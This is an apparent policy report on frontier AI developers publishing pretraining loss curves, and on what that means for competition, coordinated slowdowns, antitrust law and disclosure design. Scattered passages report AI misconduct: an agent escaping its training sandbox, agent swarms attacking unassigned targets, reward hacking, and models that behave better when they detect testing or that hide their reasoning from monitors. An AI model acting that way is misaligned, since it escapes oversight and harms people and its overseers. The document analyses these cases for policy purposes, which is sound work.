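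Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, and to 0.732 for an unreleased model. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expected the next jump in ability at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 and thought AI might help discover better training methods as early as 2027.

A rival could use these figures to estimate when that jump would come. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, and by 0.022 a year until then. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to the next range in two and a half to four months at the faster rate, or in about one and a half to two and a half years at the slower one. But a rival would not know what the new model could do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would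 appear at which level of loss.

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits to loosen as safety methods improved. They also praised competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

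They argued that without shared limits, cautious developers would fall behind, which is the same problem that makes a safety pause fragile. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Rivals could therefore discuss the proposal but had no specific rules to follow yet.

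OpenAI also chose when to publish. It kept its loss figures private while they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then released them once they showed rapid progress. Firms in experiments are similarly selective about what they reveal. The timing fits a commercial motive, because a steep curve may impress customers and investors, but it also fits a concern for safety, because rapid progress is a good reason to worry. Legal pressure may also have contributed. California's attorney general had sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing.

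### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and described this as "responding in kind". The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports that the curve ran from a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. It also included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, with losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

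These loss levels are not comparable between companies because each company tests its models on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. A direct comparison would make Claude 1 look far better than OpenAI's newest model, which had a loss of 0.732, even though Claude 1 was more than three years older and much weaker.

A model's loss also depends on how it divides up text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that −ln *p* adds up to 20 over the passage for both. If one divides the passage into 25 pieces and the other into 50, their losses per piece are 0.8 and 0.4.

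Comparing percentage changes avoids some of this difficulty. From mid-2024 to late 2026, loss fell by about 16% between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, and by about 15% between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2. Some of the loss is unavoidable because no model can predict every choice a programmer makes, and nobody outside the companies knows how much. The companies may therefore have improved at different rates despite the similar percentages. If the unavoidable part were 0.5 for OpenAI and 0.1 for Anthropic, OpenAI would have removed about 35% of its avoidable loss and Anthropic about 23%.

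Anthropic's reply was more useful to rivals in another way, because Kaplan also published scores on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of finished models into one number. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, Anthropic's unreleased November model 186.3 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4. The comparison somewhat favours Anthropic, which tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models as the public can use them. Even so, OpenAI learned that Anthropic probably had a considerably stronger model in reserve. OpenAI had published the loss of its own unreleased model, but no capability score that Anthropic could compare with its own.

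These figures also show that rivals can learn of a developer's progress sooner from disclosure than from a product launch. In August, Anthropic had an internal model with almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which it released later. A rival watching only Anthropic's products would not have seen that level of pretraining until Fable 5.2 came out, whereas Kaplan's chart let rivals see the November model while it was still unreleased. In the models of pacing, learning of a rival's progress sooner can determine whether developers can hold back together, but only if they expect the information to keep coming, and neither company had a legal duty to publish its next figure.

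### What a limit on loss would leave out

Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it as the basis for a limit, partly because it does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's essay. The scores can be compared across the two companies, but the losses only within each one.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
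|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A regulator that saw only loss could not have told the three Claude models apart.

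A limit on pretraining would also change how developers train. Suppose a developer divides 100 units of computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and a model's capability equals the square root of the first amount plus the square root of the second. Capability is highest, at 14.1, when the developer uses 50 units for each. If a limit holds pretraining to 20 units and the developer leaves reinforcement learning at 50, capability falls by 18%, to 11.5. If the developer instead moves the spare 30 units into reinforcement learning, capability falls by only 5%, to 13.4. That shift increases the training the limit doesn't measure by 60%.

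The trade-off is unknown, but Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best such models improved overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less, because the estimate comes from a period when developers could still improve their pretraining, and under a cap they would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold under a cap.

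Developers could also make their loss look worse than it should. They could change how training slows towards the end of a run, or give the model additional goals besides predicting text, without weakening the finished product. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a poor figure does the developer almost no harm. A developer that wanted a lower capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie about its tests, and auditors would be more likely to catch a lie. This objection is strong where a rule sets a limit, but weaker where developers only publish the figure, because they then have less reason to distort it.

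The most important safety objection is that the unmeasured training may be riskier. In reinforcement learning, a scoring mistake can teach a model to pursue the score in unwanted ways. Anthropic uses thousands of separate reinforcement learning tasks, so there are many chances for such a mistake. Kaplan warned that relying more on reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path".

Kaplan supported this with an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together. On the audit's misalignment score, where lower is better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The larger models behaved better, which suggests that strong pretraining helps. But Kaplan acknowledged that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason.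 The audit also did not compare models with the same base but different amounts of reinforcement learning, so it only indirectly supports the claim that shifting effort into reinforcement learning would be dangerous.

A serious counterargument is that better pretraining may leave monitors with less to read. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, and OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepted this but expected the monitoring models to improve as well. Both companies may be right about the danger they emphasise. If so, limiting only one kind of training would push developers towards the other danger.

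Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning while also tracking what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That would close the gap in measurement, but if developers published all of it, rivals would also learn much more about one another.

### Whether the developers slowed down

Anthropic appeared to show restraint the week after OpenAI's publication. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the stated reasons were to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

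OpenAI's chart is unlikely to have caused the delay. Amodei had called for a slower pace before Pachocki published the chart, and Pachocki's essay linked to that call. The run was due in November, so Anthropic may well have decided to postpone it before the 22nd. If either company influenced the other, Anthropic's public argument for pacing seems at least as likely to have prompted OpenAI's disclosure as the reverse.

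The delay has some signs of restraint for safety, since training starts later and Anthropic says it is using the time for safety work. But Anthropic announced a minimum period rather than a wait for the model to pass a stated test. It was also in a good position to wait, because it already had an unreleased model that scored 6.9 points above its best product. And the delay applied to pretraining, so Kaplan's argument applies too. Unless Anthropic leaves the chips idle or moves them to safety research, it can use them for reinforcement learning in the meantime. Figures on how it divided its computing power before and during the delay would show how much it held back.

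In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of its restricted training environment. Altman and Brockman said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause came two months before either company published its loss, so a frightening incident was enough to make a developer stop without data on its rivals. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) also called for stronger safeguards and international coordination, so OpenAI's interest in shared limits also predated the exchange of charts.

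Anthropic's decision to publish has simpler explanations than tacit coordination. OpenAI had won public praise for its chart, and Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures or explain why loss was a poor measure. Kaplan did both four days later. A company that cared only about its reputation for openness might have done the same.

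So far, one disclosure has led to another, but that is not evidence of slower training or softer competition. By early December, neither company had adopted a common limit, and two weeks was too short for prices, usage limits or release dates to change much in response. Observers were still calling on Google to publish. In the airline study, the number of seats fell only on routes where every legacy airline had talked about capacity, so an exchange between two of several leading developers may be too narrow to support either kind of coordination.

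There is equally little evidence that the charts led either company to try to catch up with the other. Both companies' losses were already falling faster in 2026, before either had published anything. The figures may still affect decisions about the next round of training runs, especially at OpenAI, which now knows more about Anthropic's unreleased models than Anthropic knows about OpenAI's. If OpenAI brings forward a large run in early 2027, its plans from before 4 December would help show whether Kaplan's figures were the reason.

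Whether a common limit would exclude newcomers depends on what it requires. A cap on the most advanced models would stop the leaders first and let newcomers catch up. A duty to demonstrate adequate safeguards could instead shut newcomers out if only rich companies could afford the monitoring and testing. The proposals may also be less self-serving than they appear, since a cap on loss would restrict OpenAI just as its pretraining is improving quickly, and a cap on capability scores would probably stop Anthropic before OpenAI. However, these are only proposals, and they still lack the details that would favour one company over another.

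### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic warned that Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software, and gave selected organisations access so they could repair the flaws. In Ding's model, such a warning may lead others to pursue the same capability. Anthropic's warning was more direct than the ones Ding describes because it identified a particular model and what it could do.

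OpenAI's progress accelerated in 2026, and it went on to release much stronger models, but the warning cannot have started the acceleration. Cotra and Denain found that it began in February, two months before the warning. They dated models by their release, so OpenAI must have begun training the first of the improved models even earlier. gw links the change to a model code-named Spud, from around March.

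The April warning could still have added to the acceleration. gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra at five or six months, and cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI therefore had time to start a run after the warning and finish it by the autumn. Cotra and Denain fitted their trend with a single change of speed, and OpenAI released only a few models after that change, so a second, smaller acceleration in the spring would be hard to detect. gw also suggests that OpenAI may have had spare computing power to use once it had solved its earlier pretraining problems.

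Anthropic's own figures show that released models can be a misleading sign of restraint. Mythos Preview had a loss of 0.250, as did Claude Fable 5 in June, and Fable 5.1 had a loss of 0.248 in August. By then Anthropic already had the internal model with a loss of 0.238, and its capability score had risen from 169.9 with Fable 5 to 174.6 with Fable 5.1. An outsider who saw only the three released models' losses might have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had almost stopped improving its pretraining after its warning.

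The restricted release may have put some companies at a disadvantage. A security firm without access to the model could not offer its customers the same search for flaws as a firm with access. But that disadvantage came from limiting who could use the model, and would have existed even if Anthropic had said nothing in public. The restriction also had an obvious safety purpose, since attackers could have exploited the same flaws before anyone repaired them.

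### A rumour and the Navier–Stokes problem

The most direct evidence that news about a competitor can change what a developer works on comes from mathematics. OpenAI has said that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing rumours of a rival's advance. The problem is to determine whether solutions to the equations that describe how fluids flow always remain smooth. One of OpenAI's models later solved it.

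The news was a rumour, though, and no developer had published anything. Secrecy therefore does not reliably prevent pursuit, because staff talk and rivals guess. A rumour that exaggerates a company's lead may even provoke a stronger response than accurate data would. The Soviet Union's false claims about its missiles had a similar effect on the United States. But an official announcement would reach more rivals and leave them less room for doubt, so this episode does not show that publication would have caused less pursuit.

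OpenAI might also have tried the problem without the rumour. It is one of the most famous in mathematics, and an obvious target for a company whose models had begun to solve open problems. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that the solution came from GPT-6.2 Astra or from an internal model that shared its pretraining. If so, the rumour may only have led OpenAI to try an existing model, or one already in training, on a new task. That takes far less time and money than bringing forward a frontier training run, so the episode is weak evidence that a rumour would make a developer bring one forward.

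This kind of pursuit was also mostly harmless. Two companies racing to solve a mathematical problem may waste some effort, but the public gets a proof sooner. Pursuit becomes a safety problem when a developer shortens its testing or trains a more dangerous model to catch up. OpenAI's account of its work on Navier–Stokes is not evidence that it did either.

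## Competition law and shared data on restraint

Under US and European competition law, a developer can legally slow down in response to a rival's published figures, but two developers that agree to slow down might break the law, whatever their reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic made their loss curves public, but executives at several developers have also called for a common pace, and four of their customers have sued.

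### Reacting to a rival and agreeing with one

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, applies only to agreements. If two developers read the same public report and each postpones its next training run, expecting the other to do the same, neither has broken section 1, even if both earn more as a result. Such tacit coordination is mostly legal in the US, even when it harms buyers. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that point to an agreement, and that parallel conduct each firm might have chosen alone is not enough.

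Firms can agree without writing anything down or even speaking. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent the same letter to eight film distributors, listing all eight as recipients, and asked them to restrict how other cinemas showed their films. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each distributor knew the plan depended on the others joining and took part.

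US courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, and that a joint promise to stop developing and releasing models looks much like such an agreement.

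Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough, and presumed that firms that stay in the market use what they learn from each other. But a concerted practice requires some contact between firms, and they remain free to adapt to what they see their rivals doing.

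The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Justice Department, can also act against a developer that invites a rival to collude, even if the rival doesn't accept. In 2006 it acted against Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts, over statements on an earnings call. Valassis had said it would leave its main rival's customers alone if the rival did the same, and would otherwise go back to cutting prices.

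Anthropic has made a statement with a similar structure. Felstead quotes the company as expecting to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so". But Anthropic gave safety as its reason, said nothing about prices or customers, and set no terms that a rival could simply accept. Also, Valassis settled, so no court tested the FTC's theory.

### What rivals may tell one another

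Courts have looked mainly at how current the shared data is, how closely it identifies individual firms, and whether buyers can see it too.

| Case | What rivals shared | Who else could see it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Maple Flooring* (US, 1925) | Past sales, prices and stocks, without naming the seller | Trade press and government | Lawful |
| *Container Corporation* (US, 1969) | Latest price quoted to a particular customer | Nobody | Unlawful |
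| *Todd v. Exxon* (US, 2001) | Current pay and future pay budgets | Nobody | Suit could go ahead |
| *Banco BPN* (EU, 2024) | Planned loan margins and each bank's recent lending | Nobody | Could be unlawful without proof of effects |

The flooring makers exchanged figures through a trade association, which also gave the figures to trade journals that most buyers read. The Supreme Court accepted that such data might stabilize prices, but did not think firms broke the law by being better informed.

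In *Container Corporation*, makers of cardboard boxes asked each other what price they had last quoted a customer, and a firm that asked expected to answer the same question later. The 18 firms supplied about 90% of the boxes shipped from plants in the south-eastern US, and customers chose mainly on price because the boxes were so alike. The firms never agreed on a price, but the Court concluded that the exchange had weakened price competition. It later made clear in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that exchanging prices is not automatically illegal.

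In *Todd*, the appeals court extended this reasoning from prices to pay. An Exxon employee accused 14 oil and petrochemical companies of sharing detailed salary data to hold down wages. The court gave weight to the companies' regular meetings, their discussion of future budgets and their failure to publish the data, which employees could otherwise have used to compare employers. Frontier developers would raise the same concerns if they privately exchanged information about computing budgets or researchers' pay.

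In *Banco BPN*, Portuguese banks had exchanged information on loans for about a decade. The Court of Justice ruled that an exchange of information can restrict competition "by object" even if the firms agreed on nothing else. An authority then need not prove the exchange's effects. The information must be both confidential and strategic. It is strategic if it helps reveal what a firm intends to do about something on which firms compete. The date and size of an unreleased training run could easily qualify.

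The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say much the same about private exchanges, but treat information that is equally available to everyone more leniently. They still warn that a company can signal its intentions to competitors through public announcements, especially if these describe specific future plans without committing the company to its customers. An essay speculating about next year's pace of development doesn't commit a developer the way a promise to deliver a new model to buyers by March does.

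These distinctions only partly match the economics. The law treats publication as a safeguard because buyers can use the data, yet Danish concrete prices rose after a public authority published them. Alberta's electricity offers were anonymous, but rivals still recognised one another. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that a lawful form of disclosure is harmless.

### What a duty to publish protects

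A developer that files a report because California requires it has not thereby made an agreement with its rivals. Felstead argues this about a stronger law, which required developers to stop at set capability thresholds, and calls compliance with it "plainly not a conspiracy among competitors". The same reasoning applies to a duty to publish. In Europe, Article 101 applies only to what firms do on their own initiative, so it does not cover conduct where the law leaves them no choice. Published information also does not meet the confidentiality test in *Banco BPN*.

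But this protection covers only what the law requires. SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework and decide what to redact, so developers that agreed to use the same stopping point or redact the same results could not claim that the statute required it. The same would be true if they published their reports separately and then agreed on a private call how each would respond to them.

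Government encouragement doesn't exempt an agreement from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court answered that only Congress could grant immunity. So the White House accord doesn't by itself protect the six companies that signed it from antitrust liability. This would matter a great deal if they agreed to a common limit on training, but it matters little while their commitments consist of hiring auditors and forming safety teams.

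A duty to publish also makes secret collusion harder to prove. If three developers that normally keep their plans private all postpone training runs in the same month, a plaintiff can ask how each knew that the others would wait, and private contact is an obvious answer. Once a rule makes them publish those plans, each can reply that it read the others' reports. The rule would help developers coordinate and also give them an innocent explanation for it. Dated internal records, which an enforcer could demand, would then be more valuable as evidence.

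### The subscribers' suit

On 12 September 2026, Amodei made the call for a common pace that led to the lawsuit. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had assigned to them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

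Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second were legally difficult and would need government support.

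Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals the same day, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* places the plaintiffs in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

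*Buist v. Anthropic* rests almost entirely on executives' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) sets out the sequence. Amodei wrote in an essay that certain safety conversations would need a waiver from competition law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew the risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are false.

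Lehane's remark is the most useful to them because it suggests private contact before the public statements. But rivals can work together on, for example, tests for dangerous behaviour without agreeing on speed. Altman's words are ambiguous too. ABC News quotes him as saying that OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence", which sounds more like reassuring the public about safety than delaying models.

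None of the statements Stan describes sets a rate of progress, a date or a penalty for going faster, so it would be hard to say what a developer had to do to break the supposed pact. Amodei's plan also made the relevant step depend on government support, which would be unusual for a conspiracy, even a public one.

The plaintiffs also have difficulty showing harm. They sued less than a week after the essay, before anyone could have seen an effect on products, and Anthropic has since released a stronger model. Anthropic's later decision to postpone its November pre-training run gives them an actual delay to cite, but Anthropic announced it alone. If a subscription costs $20 a month and a model that arrives six weeks late would have made it worth 10% more, each subscriber loses about $2.80, and ten million subscribers lose $28 million. Successful plaintiffs in US competition cases recover three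 times their loss, so even a weak claim can worry a company's lawyers.

A suit could still succeed if its evidence is public. In 2016, a federal judge let passengers pursue a case against four US airlines over limits on seats, partly because of executives' public statements about capacity discipline. But those passengers also had evidence of years of conduct.

As of late September, *Buist* was days old and the court had not ruled on whether the complaint described an illegal agreement. Under *Twombly*, courts normally decide that question before plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which is where any agreement on pace would appear.

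### Whether safety can excuse a slowdown

If the plaintiffs proved an agreement, the developers would want to argue that it made the world safer, but the leading case is against them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, saying that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Under the rule of reason, courts weigh an agreement's effects on competition and don't accept a general claim that competition is dangerous.

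Felstead sees some room to distinguish AI, because the worst harm would fall on people who neither buy nor sell it, and because a court might be more lenient towards a pause that began only when a model failed a safety test. This is plausible, but the engineers also claimed to be protecting the public, not just their clients, from collapsing buildings. A developer would do better to show that a narrow joint measure improved the product. For instance, a shared test for dangerous behaviour could help customers trust AI models and buy more of them.

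Competition authorities have acted against agreements to hold back technology before. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the big US car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. Although neither case was about prices, they establish that slowing innovation can be illegal collusion. They are a poor moral comparison for a pause in AI training, however, because the car makers held back a technology that protected outsiders, while a pause would hold back one that may endanger them.

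European law is somewhat more open to arguments about public benefits. In 1997, makers of over 90% of the washing machines sold in Europe agreed to stop producing the least efficient models. The Commission accepted that this reduced choice, but exempted the agreement in 1999 because the electricity saved and pollution avoided were worth more than the extra cost of the machines. Developers could try the same argument for a pause, but the risk avoided would be harder to estimate than the electricity a washing machine saves. They would also have to show that consumers received a fair share of the benefit.

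The legal risk also depends on how a pause works. Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and rivals then stop work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself, but high if they sign a contract with each other. In a middle version, each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. That is easier to defend, but one developer's failed test still reduces another's output.

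Felstead's central difficulty is that the commitment, notice, verification and penalties that make a pause work also prove that the firms agreed. A law requiring every developer to report its training runs could ease this, because each could check on the others without a contract and decide separately whether to continue its own pause. The law would supply verification but not commitment or penalties, so the pause would last only as long as each developer preferred it to racing.

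### Safety standards that shut out a rival

Developers can also use safety to keep competitors out. The best-known precedent is a 1980 vote on plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, was about to approve the pipes for its electrical code, which many US states and cities routinely turned into law. Steel-pipe makers feared the competition, so they spent over $100,000 recruiting 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest steel-pipe maker, recruited 155 of them. The members rejected the plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390.

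In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of plastic pipe sued steel companies over a decision made in a private body. The steel companies replied that they had only been trying to influence legislation, which competition law permits even when the aim is to hurt a rival. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because companies with money at stake had made the decision without government supervision.

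The same distinction could matter for AI. An excluded start-up could sue if the leading developers wrote a private standard requiring monitoring that only they could afford and persuaded cloud providers to refuse any company that failed it, but usually not if they persuaded a legislature to require the same monitoring. Competition law therefore offers almost no protection against exclusion through the disclosure rules themselves, and lawmakers have to prevent it when they choose the thresholds.

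A body made up only of large developers would also be a bad place to write a standard for the whole industry. Just Security notes that the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information, includes no start-ups or smaller companies, and SpaceXAI is not a member. Nothing suggests that the forum has tried to use a standard to exclude anyone.

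### A waiver, a bill and agency guidance

Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them with a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Congress was already considering a broader measure, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had introduced on 23 July. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presents it as a defence against Chinese espionage. A summary on Capitol Releases calls it a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" for sharing threat information and coordinating defensive measures.

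The text goes further than that, with two exemptions. One allows companies to share information or assistance about serious AI security risks, including theft by foreign adversaries and models that evade human control. The other allows them to agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI, as long as their only purpose is to reduce those risks. They must first send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice that describes the risk and the planned restriction, but they don't have to wait for approval.

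The bill states that its exemption for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost data. Its exemption for agreements to delay or limit AI has no such list. A disguised cartel could still be illegal, because companies would have to prove in court that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose. But companies are more likely to share a commercial interest in delaying or limiting AI than in sharing information, so the second exemption has the greater need for an explicit list.

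The notices would also stay secret. The department could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction, and could not release them under freedom-of-information law. Customers and excluded rivals might never learn why several models were released late. The bill would therefore hide the terms of restraint from outsiders, who could normally observe restraint under a disclosure rule. Secrecy has some justification, since a notice could describe a dangerous capability, but the department could publish the length and scope of a delay without detailing the danger.

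An earlier version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), was proposed in the House in June and would have given the agencies more control.

| | House amendment, June | Banks–Schiff bill, July |
|---|---|---|
| What companies could do about a delay | Share information and assistance to coordinate it | Agree on it |
| Who receives notice | Attorney General and FTC | Head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
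| What removes protection from an injunction | Either agency determines that companies acted in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive | Companies fail to prove their purpose, or the Attorney General shows that the delay probably raises overall risk |

The July bill has support from both parties. The House version, introduced the same day, has five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). In September, Gold reported an attempt to attach an exemption to defence legislation (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

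Critics object less to safety talks than to letting the companies run them. Hanley and Rao called the request for an exemption a ruse, but they still proposed a way to structure the talks until the federal government takes charge. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf questioned Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks obey supervisors because the government can punish them, whereas an evaluator invited by a developer has no such power behind it. Karpf also observed that Amodei's concern had not led Anthropic to delay its stock-market listing. That is a fair point about incentives, but a company's need for money doesn't mean it is wrong about a danger.

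A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate on 16 September for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. In its letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition warned that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. Government standards would also remove much of the legal problem, since developers that slowed down to obey them would not be agreeing with one another to do so. The plaintiffs in *Buist* don't oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

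Some doubt that the developers could form a cartel in any case. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, points out that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join one. A developer outside the arrangement could win customers from those inside it, which would limit a slowdown meant to raise profits and undermine one meant to improve safety.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition specialists whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Most rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One feared that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, any fashionable social goal might do so next. Another wanted quick replies when companies ask whether a specific plan is legal. Just Security reports that such replies often take months, and developers may need to respond to a dangerous model within days. Miller, in *4 Paths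 To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

By June 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC had opened a joint public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Felstead notes that several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety work. In March, he had suggested in Lawfare that they promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. That would help developers that want to share tests or warnings. It would help less with an agreement to pause, because guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or the courts.

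## Choosing the audience, detail and timing of disclosure

Lawmakers can decide separately who sees a developer's information, how detailed it is and how soon they see it. Each choice involves a tradeoff, because most ways of keeping information from rivals also keep it from people who could use it to make AI safer.

Suppose a developer's model passes a danger threshold partway through training, and the developer now has to notify someone. The developer had set the threshold at 10 successes in 20 attempts to break into well-defended test networks, and the model succeeded 14 times. The developer plans to finish training in two months and release the model two months later.

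### Evidence of danger and measures of progress

The notice could contain two kinds of information. Hazard evidence, such as which attacks worked, which software was vulnerable and which safeguards failed, helps people reduce the danger. Progress measures, such as the computing power used so far, the pretraining loss and the planned release date, show how far and how fast the developer is advancing. Software makers can do little with progress measures, whereas a rival could use them to decide whether to speed up. But a rule can't simply leave them out, because outsiders need them to judge whether a developer is slowing down.

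The score of 14 out of 20 belongs to both kinds. If a regulator disclosed only that the model had passed the threshold, rivals would learn less, but outsiders could not distinguish this model from one that had broken into all 20 networks.

Some developers already share evidence of hazards with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that the Forum's six members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks or at acting without supervision. Members may use what they learn only for listed safety purposes, such as testing their own models or planning for incidents.

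Capabilities of concern are nearly a measure of progress. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* calls them "capability advances". A member that learns about the model in the example is allowed to use this information to improve its own safety tests, but not to plan a bigger training run. This limit is hard to enforce because executives can't forget that they are behind once they find out.

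### Who receives the notice

If the developer publishes the whole notice, independent researchers can check its reasoning and customers can prepare. But attackers learn which software is vulnerable before anyone has repaired it, and rivals learn about the model four months before its release.

The developer could instead notify only a regulator. In a similar aviation program, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and it removes identifying details before sharing them. Removing those details protects people well when there are many thousands of pilots, but it would do little to hide the source of a report when there are only a few frontier developers.

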